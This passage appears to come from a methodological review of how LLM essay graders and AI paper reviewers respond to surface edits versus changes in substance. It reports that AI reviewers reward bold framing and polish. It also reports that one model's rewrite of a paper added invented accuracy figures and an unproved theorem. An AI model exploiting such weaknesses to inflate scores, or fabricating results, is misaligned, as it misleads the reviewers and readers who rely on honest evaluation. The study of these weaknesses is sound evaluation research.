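Similar concerns apply to dialects, though the evidence comes from outside education. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes. This edit test measured judgements of the writer, and a model could make these associations without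 marking essays differently. Repeating the test with a marking rubric would check whether the marks change too.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results look further apart than they are, because the two studies calculate effect sizes differently. Jadhav and colleagues report a d of 4.25 for informal essays graded by Llama, while the largest effect in Walsh and Ivan's spelling test is 1.28. Judging by their figures, Jadhav and colleagues seem to have divided by the standard deviation of the *changes* in score, which is small when every essay loses about the same amount. Walsh and Ivan seem to have divided by the standard deviation of the *scores*, which is larger.

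Dividing the points lost by the width of the scale avoids this problem. Qwen took off 0.30 points for grammar and spelling errors, or 3% of the distance from 1 to 10. Walsh and Ivan's system took off 0.13 points when 30% of the characters were wrong, also 3% of its scale from 1 to 5. Llama took off more, at 7%. The big losses were for non-native phrasing (10% to 15%) and informal language (13% to 21%), which Walsh and Ivan didn't test. Their nearest equivalent, the simplest rewrites, lost about 6%.

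Several differences between the studies could explain the remaining gap.

- **The criterion.** Walsh and Ivan's system looks for specific behaviours, such as inviting the group to comment on a plan. A student can show these in any style. Jadhav and colleagues asked whether the content of an essay was correct, and an argumentative essay on a social topic doesn't have a correct answer. A judge with such a vague criterion may fall back on its general impression.
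- **How the score is made.** Jadhav and colleagues' models chose the score themselves. In Walsh and Ivan's system the regression chooses it, and style can affect the result only by changing which features the language model finds.
- **The models.** GPT-5 models are newer and more capable than Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Walsh and Ivan themselves warn that their results may not hold for weaker models.
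- **The edits.** Random typos don't change what a student is claiming. Turning a formal essay into casual speech can easily drop a qualification or make a reason vaguer, and then a lower grade would be fair.

The last of these is a problem even when an edit replaces only single words. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a judge on edited student answers and found that paraphrasing did no harm, typos did some, and replacing words with synonyms did the most. In some cases where the judge rejected a correct answer, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

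Nobody has yet determined which of these explanations is right, but the experiment wouldn't be difficult. A tester could take Jadhav and colleagues' essays, have independent readers remove any pair whose content differs, and have one current model grade the rest under two rubrics, one vague and one that lists specific features. If the penalty disappeared under the specific rubric, the vague criterion would be the cause.

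### Layout changes in ten essays

In the RAND Corporation's test of four judges, changing an essay's layout seemed to disrupt scoring more than rewording it did. Dev and colleagues used essays from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative writing by American students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6. The judges were GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick from 2025. On average, they gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays, but to only 35–52.5% of the essays with a new layout.

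This measure mixes accuracy with stability because it counts how often the judge's score matches a target score for the essay. If the target is 3 and the judge gives a 4 to both the original and the edited copy, the judge fails the test even though the edit didn't change its score. The figure for essays that Dev and colleagues resubmitted unedited shows how much this flaw matters.

| Edit | Scores that match the target | Average distance from the target, in points |
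|---|---|---|
| None (the identical text again) | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Blank lines added or removed | 35% | 1.30 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 0.50 |
| Lines indented | 40% | 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 0.95 |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 0.83 |

The judges matched the target for only 37.5% of the unedited texts. They matched it more often after two of the three layout edits, so it makes little sense to say that those two edits did harm.

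The right-hand column shows the average error across the four judges, which gives a different ranking. Scores for paraphrased essays were further from their targets than scores for essays with extra spaces or indented lines. The judges scored most of the paraphrases exactly right, but their errors on the rest averaged more than two points. Only the change in blank lines looks bad on both measures.

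Even that result is uncertain, because Dev and colleagues used just ten essays for each of these tests. One essay moves a judge's result by ten percentage points. If a judge matches the target on six essays, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 26% to 88%. Using four judges helps less than it might seem, because they all scored the same ten essays.

Dev and colleagues also suggest that typos are more likely to disrupt a judge than changes in content are, but they didn't test typos, and Walsh and Ivan's results suggest the opposite. The RAND tool is useful, but a tester who wants to measure invariance should compare the judge's score for the edited copy with its own scores for the original.

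### Rubrics that reward correct language

Sometimes a judge that rewards polish is following its rubric. In Estonia's national exam for 12th-graders, spelling and grammar are worth 20 of the essay's 60 points, and content is worth 25. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models on trial versions of the country's school-leaving exams. They explain that a marker chooses a level from 1 to 5 for each criterion and multiplies it by a weight, which is 4 for spelling and grammar. If correcting the errors raises an essay from level 2 to level 4 on that criterion, its total should rise by eight points, and a judge that kept the total the same would be wrong.

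A Korean study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), shows how much of a total score can come from correct language. It analysed 30 argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all models from around 2024. Three university students of Korean language and literature, not AI judges, marked the essays using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria.

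Essays by models averaged 71.79 points and those by students 53.44, a lead of 18.35 points. Spelling and similar conventions account for 4.72 points of the lead, and a suitably formal register for another 3.47. Together they make up 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the lead. The models' essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings (24 essays with three markers each) and full marks for register in 70.

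The study didn't test edited essays, but its scores allow a rough estimate of how much polishing could raise a mark. If an editor brought the students' spelling and register up to the models' level and changed nothing else, the average student essay would rise from about 53 points to about 62. The students' essays had the highest average for creative content, 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the models, though the three markers agreed poorly on that criterion.

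The rubric contributed a lot to this result. It gives half of its points to expression, while the official Korean framework that inspired it gives expression 10 points out of 45. The three markers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they recorded a guess about the source of each essay as they scored it. The sample had only six student essays, so the 44.7% shouldn't be taken as a general figure. Even so, anyone who tests an AI judge on total scores should first check how many points the rubric gives for polish.

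### Whether AI judges value what teachers value

Christodoulou and Wheadon argue that AI judges broadly value the same things in children's writing as teachers do. Their main evidence is that AI judges agree with teachers about as often as teachers agree with each other. A judge that looks only at prose can also reach that level of agreement, so it helps to look at studies that break the marks down by criterion.

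*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared teachers with five models from 2023 and 2024. The Technical University of Munich's summary of the study, *AI as Essay Grader*, reports that the teachers looked especially at whether the plot was logical and how good the main part was, while GPT-4 often gave higher marks for smooth prose and a tidy layout. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gave an essay similar scores on every criterion once they had formed a general impression of it. OpenAI's o1, a newer model, distinguished between the criteria more as the teachers did. Even so, the paper reports that o1's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the teachers' on only two criteria, both concerning language, which were "spelling and punctuation" and "expression".

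This is only weak evidence against Christodoulou and Wheadon's view. The models are old, and they scored separate criteria, while No More Marking's judges choose between two pieces of writing. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 also suggests that newer models may score more like teachers. But in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) still found fairly weak agreement between human markers and GPT and Llama models used without special training, and the agreement varied with the essay's characteristics.

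Some disagreements with teachers don't matter for an edit test. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper that found AI tools typically more generous than human markers. If a judge gives every text half a point too much, the error cancels out when the tester subtracts the original's score from the edited copy's, though it would matter a great deal to a university that used the marks.

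The tendency to form one general impression matters more, because it would let a change in grammar affect the mark for argument. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for the cause of this tendency inside the models. They took 26 good answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English and used Llama 3.3 70B to damage one quality at a time, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Two trained markers checked each damaged version.

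1. They had a model read the good and the damaged versions, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.
2. They subtracted the average activations for the versions with damaged grammar from those for the good versions. The result is a "direction" that represents good grammar inside the model. They did the same for the other qualities.
3. They pushed the activations along one of these directions while the model scored a damaged answer, and measured how much the score changed.

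Pushing along the direction that matched an answer's weakness helped the answer only slightly more than pushing along a different quality's direction. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect, even in the seven models that agreed best with human markers. If the models kept the criteria separate, pushing along the grammar direction should have helped an answer with bad grammar much more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. For the longer tasks, the directions for different qualities were partly distinct, so the models represented the qualities separately to some extent but didn't use them separately when producing a score.

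Huang and colleagues tested 25 open models that were small by current standards, with at most 10.3 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may not apply to the models that schools would use. It does offer a reason why telling a judge to ignore grammar might fail, as it did for Jadhav and colleagues. Marking each criterion separately may help, but only if the model can judge each one independently of the others.

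Human markers can have the same biases. Huang and colleagues note that people also let one quality affect their marks for others. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which human raters gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors, and they suggest that AI may be better than people at ignoring spelling. If so, a judge with exactly the teachers' values would be less suitable for Walsh and Ivan's test. None of these studies of AI judges had teachers mark both the original and the edited essays, so it isn't clear whether the judges respond to spelling more or less than teachers do.

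## Testing judges of research papers

Research papers suit an edit test better than student essays do, because a tester can hold more of their content fixed. A language model can rewrite the prose without changing the methods, results or equations, and a script can partly check this by comparing the original and edited files. Machine learning researchers usually write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many post their source files online, so a tester can edit a whole paper and compile it into a PDF that looks like any other submission.

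ICLR publishes its human reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so a tester can choose papers of every standard and group them by those scores instead of the AI judge's. But the scores are only a rough guide to any one paper's quality. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, calculated that the scores of two reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only 0.18. The human scores also apply only to the original paper, so they can't show how much a rewrite should change a judge's score.

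### Six features of presentation

Li and colleagues picked their 120 ICLR 2026 submissions by human score, 20 from each of six bands. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper 12 times, each time raising or lowering one of six features of its presentation, which produced 2,880 versions. In another 1,200 versions, the models raised all six features together, sometimes over several rounds or with the help of a review.

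Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the papers without being told which ones were rewrites. They gave each paper an overall score on ICLR's scale, where 10 is the maximum and 6 means just good enough to accept. Each model did the reviews once with an ordinary instruction and once with a stricter one. The stricter instruction lowered the scores but didn't consistently reduce the effects of presentation, so the table averages over both instructions.

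| Feature | Raised version | Lowered version | Change when raised | Change when lowered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Stresses the favourable comparisons in the results | Plays them down | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty stance | Presents the claims and their novelty assertively | Presents them cautiously | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope | Describes the findings as broadly as the evidence allows | Ties them to the settings tested | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
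| Contributions | Announces them prominently | Blends them into the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose a new method scores 71 on a benchmark and its best rival scores 69. One version of the paper could truthfully state that the method beats every rival, and the opposite version could report the two numbers without comment. Changing "use" to "employ" throughout would be a vocabulary edit.

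For evidence, novelty and scope, the raised version outscored the lowered one on more than 100 of the 120 papers. The share of reviews with a score of at least 6 differed between the two versions by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope.

Simpler vocabulary had little effect on the average score. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.07 to +0.07 points under the ordinary instruction and −0.08 to +0.10 under the stricter one, which is narrow enough to be good evidence that the average effect is tiny. Individual reviewers did have preferences. Under the ordinary instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the more sophisticated versions 0.14 to 0.23 points higher than the simpler ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5 mini scored the simpler versions 0.17 points higher when Opus 4.8 wrote them.

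### Why framing counted for more than wording

The most likely explanation is that the reviewers accepted many of the papers' claims about their own work. A reviewer has to judge whether the work is new and whether the results are strong. Checking novelty requires knowledge of earlier research, and checking claims of superiority requires looking at the results tables. A model that skips these checks will respond to how a paper frames its work, while the choice between "use" and "employ" gives it no information about novelty or the strength of the results.

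The reviewers' separate scores for soundness, contribution and presentation fit this explanation. For papers that reviewers had originally given a 6 or 7 under the stricter instruction, the contribution score differed by 0.47 points between the versions that stressed the evidence and those that played it down. The soundness score differed by 0.35 and the presentation score by only 0.06, all on four-point scales. Presentation should have differed the most if reviewers preferred one version only because it was better written.

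*LLM-REVal* reports a related pattern in unedited papers. Three AI reviewers scored papers that mainly expose failures or risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers that propose new methods, although human reviewers had scored the two groups equally. The two groups differ in much more than framing, so this is weaker evidence than an edit test, but it also suggests that AI reviewers favour work with a positive message.

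Wording may affect scores more when the writing is worse. The ICLR papers were mostly written in competent English, and the models' rewrites were presumably fluent whether they aimed for simple or sophisticated prose. None of the 12 kinds of edit added grammatical errors or slang, which lowered scores when Jadhav and colleagues had models mark student essays. The results therefore don't show that these reviewers would judge a paper in broken English fairly.

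### Differences between the reviewing models

All five reviewers preferred evidence to be stressed rather than played down, but they disagreed about whether the rewritten papers were better than the originals. The table shows each reviewer's average change in score under the ordinary instruction when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting.

| Reviewer | Evidence stressed | Evidence played down |
|---|---|---|
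| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.36 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.31 | −0.44 |

Sonnet 5 lowered its scores for nearly every kind of rewrite, but the comparison of opposite versions shows that it had the same preference as the other models.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out when a conference averages several reviews, because the reviewers have different backgrounds and biases. AI reviewers are more alike. On 60 ICLR papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that agreement may reflect real quality that the human reviewers judged less consistently. But if every AI reviewer scores confident framing higher, averaging more of their reviews won't remove that bias.

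### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

Rewriting tended to raise an AI reviewer's scores for papers the reviewer had originally scored low and reduce them for papers it had scored high. When the rewriting models stressed the evidence, papers that had originally scored 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while papers that had scored 8 or more lost 0.19.

Li and colleagues warn that the limits of the scale and regression to the mean may explain part of the apparent benefit of bold framing for weak papers, and their data suggest that these explain most of it. In most cases a reviewer scored each original only once under each instruction, so one unlucky score affected the apparent gain of every rewrite of that paper. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.8's rewrites of the 12 papers it had scored lowest, the average gain was 0.67 points both for the versions that stressed the evidence and for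 those that played it down.

Grouping the papers by their human scores removes most of the problem, because those scores don't contain the AI reviewer's random error. When the models raised all six features at once, the average score change ranged from +1.42 for papers with the lowest AI scores to −0.88 for those with the highest. When the papers were grouped by human score, every group gained between 0.10 and 0.28 points. Human and AI scores agree only moderately, so this grouping would shrink the differences somewhat even if weak papers really did gain more, but very little difference remains.

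The gaps between opposite versions don't have this weakness, because both versions of a paper share the same baseline.

Even so, the averages poorly predict how rewriting would change a particular paper's score. A paper's average score across its 12 kinds of rewrite had a correlation of 0.86 between the ordinary and the stricter instruction, but its average change from the original had a correlation of only 0.08. Papers that gained under one instruction were hardly more likely than the rest to gain under the other.

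### Whether the rewrites kept the science

These results are evidence against the reviewers only if the rewriting models didn't change the scientific content. The automatic checks couldn't confirm that, and the models were free to revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results. A model that tries to describe a finding as broadly as the evidence allows can easily overstate it and so make a substantive edit, for example by changing "works on three sets of photographs" to "works on photographs".

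Even if the rewrites overstated the papers' claims, that would not justify the higher scores, because overstatement should lower a paper's score. The reviewers were either responding to emphasis in accurate rewrites or rewarding inaccurate ones. Some authors may have undersold their work, and a higher score could be justified where the rewrite described it more accurately, but authors competing for a place at a conference have little reason to undersell.

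The drops in score are easier to justify. A model told to play down the favourable results may leave out a comparison, which removes evidence from the paper. A very cautious version may also leave readers unsure what the authors think they found. About two-thirds of the gap for novelty and scope comes from the lowered versions, so this objection weakens those two results the most. The gap for evidence framing comes about equally from the raised and lowered versions.

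The near-zero average for vocabulary and syntax still holds despite this objection, because accidental changes in content are more likely to create an effect than to hide one. The differences between reviewers also hold, since all five, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 mini, read the same files, with any damage Opus 4.8 had done. Sonnet 5 may even have been right to mark the rewrites down.

The size of the framing effect is much less certain. Under the ordinary instruction, the gap for evidence framing was 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.30 when GPT-5.5 did. Opus 4.8 may have shifted the emphasis further or changed more of the content. To find out, people would have to compare the claims in the two versions, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did with single sentences. Human reviewers would also have to score both versions to show how much of the gap is excessive.

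### Rewriting and polishing whole papers

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source file of a paper and an AI review of it, much as a hurried author might, and asked for an improved version. The AI reviewer then scored the result. Across 60 ICLR 2026 papers and 24 combinations of instructions and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. The papers were chosen at random, so regression to the mean does not explain the rise.

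Baumann and colleagues attribute the rise in scores to style. The model changed the style, adding 52 hedging words per paper and removing 29, and adding 34 words of emphasis such as "robust" and removing 23. But its instructions also included fixing the weaknesses listed in the review and supplying missing content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and found a new section of invented accuracy figures in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. One paper about undetectable deepfakes had gained a section on its social impact, which they concede was not a bad idea.

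The experiment therefore did not test surface edits. A reviewer that reads only the PDF can't know that results are invented, and a paper with more results would normally deserve a higher score. The reviewer can, however, see that a theorem has no proof. The experiment does show that an author can get a higher score from an AI reviewer without doing any new research, which should worry conferences whatever the mechanism.

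Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help with readability and grammar, but they object to using it without oversight to rewrite papers to suit the reviewer's preferences. They also found that the rewriting made papers more alike, with the average similarity between the openings of two papers rising from 0.497 to 0.529, as measured by a program that represents the meaning of a text as numbers.

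The polishing test in *LLM-REVal* comes closer to a surface edit. A model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping content such as the reported results. The average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text. These figures come from a 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in October 2025. Its simulated conference accepted papers with an average score of at least 6, so a gain of 0.25 could get a borderline paper accepted.

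That gain is compatible with the near-zero effect of vocabulary and syntax, because polishing usually changes several features at once and its effect depends heavily on the model that does it. When Li and colleagues had models raise all six features in a single pass, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's only 0.03. The gain from polishing lies between the two. Repeatedly revising the presentation alone can raise scores more. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.21 points out of 10.

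*LLM-REVal* also compared its AI reviewers' preferences with people's. The AI reviewers scored papers written by a language model 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics. Annotators who didn't know who had written what then chose the stronger paper in each of the 15 pairs where the AI-written paper had the largest lead. In 30 judgments, they chose the human paper 17 times and the AI-written one 10 times, and called three ties. That is too few judgments to show that people prefer the human papers, but the result doesn't support the AI reviewers' preference. The comparison also can't show that style caused that preference, because the papers differed in substance as well. The language model had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments.

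A more revealing check used papers that a model had revised in response to AI reviews. The revisions scored higher than the originals, and annotators examined 174 complaints that AI reviewers had made about an original but not about its revision. The revision had addressed 81 of them. The other 93 disappeared although the problem remained. Another 56 complaints, such as requests for comparisons with other methods, also disappeared, although no rewording could have resolved them. Some of these complaints would probably also have been absent from a second review of the original papers.

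### Whether polished reviews get better marks

Researchers have also built AI judges that assess the quality of peer reviews, and polish can affect their assessments too. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tests 29 measures of review quality, all meant to assess content and not style, on 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Language models rewrote each review six times while keeping its judgments, arguments and recommendations, which gave 4,044 matched pairs. Three graduate students checked 50 of the pairs. In 94% of their answers, they judged that the two versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

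With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the rewriting significantly changed the scores on 23 of the 29 measures. Only seven measures met the study's standard for robustness, including one where the change was detectable but negligible. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same classification for 24 of the 29, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

Most of the affected measures gave the rewritten reviews higher scores. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, and ratings of comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 5. Five measures gave them lower scores, including analytical depth, which fell by 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those five compare each review with one written by a person, and the study suggests that rewriting makes a review look less like the human one.

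The robust measures mostly assess concrete things, such as how many useful insights a review has or whether it contains criticism. Measures of broad qualities like fairness and depth were much less stable. This fits the suggestion that a vague criterion led Jadhav and colleagues' judges to penalize informal essays.

The count of seven depends on an odd choice of tolerance. The study allows each measure an average change of up to 0.2 standard deviations of its own paired differences, so measures whose changes vary more are allowed a larger average change. The measure of criticism moved by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and passed, while the measure of whether a review gives examples moved by 0.018 on the same scale and failed because its changes varied less. A tolerance based on the scale would be easier to defend. At least 12 of the 29 measures moved by less than 5% of their scale, which many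 users would accept.

Some of the rise may also be deserved. A suggestion that is easier to understand is easier to act on, so a clearer review could merit a higher score for actionability even with the same content. The students judged whether the feedback was equivalent, not how useful it was. It is harder to see why a rewrite should make a review fairer or more comprehensive, but scores for both rose by 6 to 8% of the scale.

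A bias of this size matters most when researchers use such measures to compare human reviews with AI-written ones. The overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, so if an AI review beats a human one by five points on that score, the whole lead could come from the prose.

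## Testing whether the judge notices changes in substance

A program that gives every essay a 3 would pass an invariance test, so a tester also has to damage or improve the texts and check that the verdicts change.

### Why the two results need separate numbers

Chen and colleagues prove that neither $S$ (the share of surface edits that don't change the verdict) nor $R$ (the share of substantive edits that do) limits the other. A hypothetical judge that receives a label for each edit, surface or substantive, could change its verdict after exactly 10% of surface edits and any percentage of substantive ones, so an $S$ of 0.9 is compatible with every $R$ from 0 to 1. Real judges don't get such labels, but the proof shows that even perfect results on invariance tests give no information about $R$.

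Averaging the two numbers is especially misleading if the tester runs more invariance tests than sensitivity tests. With nine invariance tests and one sensitivity test, the program that always answers 3 averages 0.9. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested, has $S=0.906$ and $R=0.245$. Its average is higher than the program's (0.58 versus 0.50) if both numbers count equally, but lower once $S$ has more than about 72% of the weight.

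A better single figure is $R-(1-S)$, which is how much more often the verdict changes after substantive edits than after surface edits. It is zero for a judge that never changes its verdict, always changes it, or picks it by coin flip. But a steady judge with $S=0.95$ and $R=0.35$ scores 0.3, and so does a jumpy one with $S=R=0.65$. An exam board would probably prefer the steady judge, while a writer looking for errors might prefer the jumpy one, so testers should report both $S$ and $R$.

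### What seven judges noticed

The judges in this experiment assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. After the human checks, 246 substantive edits and 96 surface edits remained. Of the substantive edits, 116 made a claim cover more cases and 130 made it sound more certain.

To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues set their own cut-off for each judge's grades. A cut-off below every grade would pass every sentence, giving $S=1$ and $R=0$. With a cut-off in the range where most grades fall, more edits of both kinds change the verdict. For each judge, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest $R$ while keeping $S$ at 0.90 or above.

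| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | Usable cut-offs | Same grade when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 9 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 6 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 4 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 9 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 2 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 6 | 97% |
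| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | | |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the surface edits and 31.9% of the substantive ones. They respond to substance, but they miss about two-thirds of the substantive edits, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 misses 44%.

Claude Haiku 4.5's high $R$ is probably not just random variation. The model gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, but random variation would also change its verdicts after surface edits, and those changed only 8% of the time. Coarse grading can partly explain a low $R$. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so Chen and colleagues couldn't trade some of its very high $S$ for more sensitivity.

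Most of these judges are small or cheap models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. The edited texts were also single scientific sentences. Removing one "may" from a long essay harms it much less, so a good judge might reasonably give it the same score.

The judges noticed some kinds of overstatement about twice as often as others.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
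| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Covers more | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Covers more | 0.445 |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | More certain | 0.379 |
| Restate one observation as a general truth | Covers more | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Covers more | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | More certain | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge ("may") | More certain | 0.210 |

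Chen and colleagues conclude that judges detect changes that widen a claim better than changes that make it more certain. The average difference is 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189), and it is positive for all seven judges, though only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. But the two groups overlap, since judges noticed dropped conditions more often than wider populations. Chen and colleagues found that another grouping, which they thought of only after seeing the results, fits slightly better. It separates changes to explicit parts of the claim, such as who or what it covers, from changes to words like "may" and "substantially".

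The result for hedges matters most for tests of polished writing, because language models often make a text sound more certain when they rephrase it. A judge that misses four out of five removed hedges will usually fail to notice that the polished version claims too much.

Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that pressing a model for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but in the body of the paper they call this a prediction that they haven't measured.

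### How much of the agreement comes from surface form

Developers often check a judge against public collections of paired answers, in which each pair has a label for the better answer. Chen and colleagues tested how many of these labels simple programs could predict using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Collection | Labels predicted from surface form |
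|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

They describe this as a result for five collections, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

Trying to remove one surface cue can create another. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench limits the length of the better answers to keep judges from scoring well by preferring long ones. As a result, a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right on 59.7% of the pairs.

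A judge could therefore agree with two-thirds of MT-Bench's votes without reading for content. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested did better, matching 79% to 85% of the votes, excluding ties, so they must be responding to more than these simple cues. The predictors also had an advantage, because they learned from other labels in the same collection. They did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one collection and tested them on another, which was possible for only two of the 20 combinations. A surface feature can also predict the labels because it reflects quality. For example, a longer answer may be better because it explains more.

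Norman and colleagues' results show more directly that two judges can match human votes about equally often and still differ widely in how often they pick the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B matched the MT-Bench votes 84.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama was right 66.4% of the time and Claude 95.6%.

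### Varying style and substance separately

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the problem by having the same model write both the better and the worse answer to most questions. In one example, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The error barely changed the score from one reward model, which gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

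Each correct and each wrong answer is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Every correct version is compared with every wrong one, giving nine pairs per question. The styles match in three pairs, the correct answer is more elaborate in another three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the last three. A judge that always prefers the more elaborate style gets the second group entirely right and the third entirely wrong, so it does no better than guessing on those six pairs.

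The three pairs in which the wrong answer looks better are the hardest. Skywork-Reward, one of the leading reward models of 2024, chose correctly in only 46.6% of such pairs, which is worse than guessing. That result is now mainly of historical interest, but the test design is still useful.

Matching the style of the two answers doesn't remove every cue. In the chat questions, for example, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed correct ones 351. Such differences may be why Chen and colleagues' predictors still did slightly better than chance. Chen and colleagues tested 3,981 pairs, exactly three for each of the 1,327 questions, which suggests that they used only the pairs with matching styles.

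A tester can use the same design for essays. The school-day paragraph already has a version without its evidence, and polishing that version as well gives four texts.

| | Rough prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| With the trial | A | B |
| Without the trial | C | D |

A judge of argument should prefer A to D, because D lacks evidence that A includes, even though D is better written. Comparing A with C, or B with D, shows whether the judge detects the missing evidence when the version without it isn't better written. If the judge prefers A to C and B to D, but also prefers D to A, it can detect the loss of evidence but gives more weight to polish.

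### Little sign of length bias in 21 judges

Length may now be less of a problem than in 2023, when studies found large effects. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including some released as recently as March 2026. This fits Reber and colleagues' finding that the effect of length on reward models shrinks when both texts are rewrites.

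However, a correlation is weaker evidence than an edit test. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are generally better, an unbiased judge should choose them more often, and the correlation should be positive. If they are worse, a judge that prefers length could show no correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing because they used one instruction and one measure of length. All their judges also made pairwise judgments of chatbot answers, so the result doesn't show that a model marking essays from 1 to 6 would ignore padding.

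### Early tests with deliberately damaged texts

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured the sensitivity of judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had done so. Doddapaneni and Khan's test used 2,400 edited answers. Of these, 516 should have kept their score, and the rest contained errors that should have lowered it, such as spelling mistakes, wrong facts, calculation errors or events in the wrong order. On average, the judges missed more than half of the drops in quality.

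The table converts their results for GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, into $S$ and $R$.

| Instruction | $S$ | $R$, long-form writing | $R$, facts | $R$, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Explain, then score | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Explain, then score with a rubric | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

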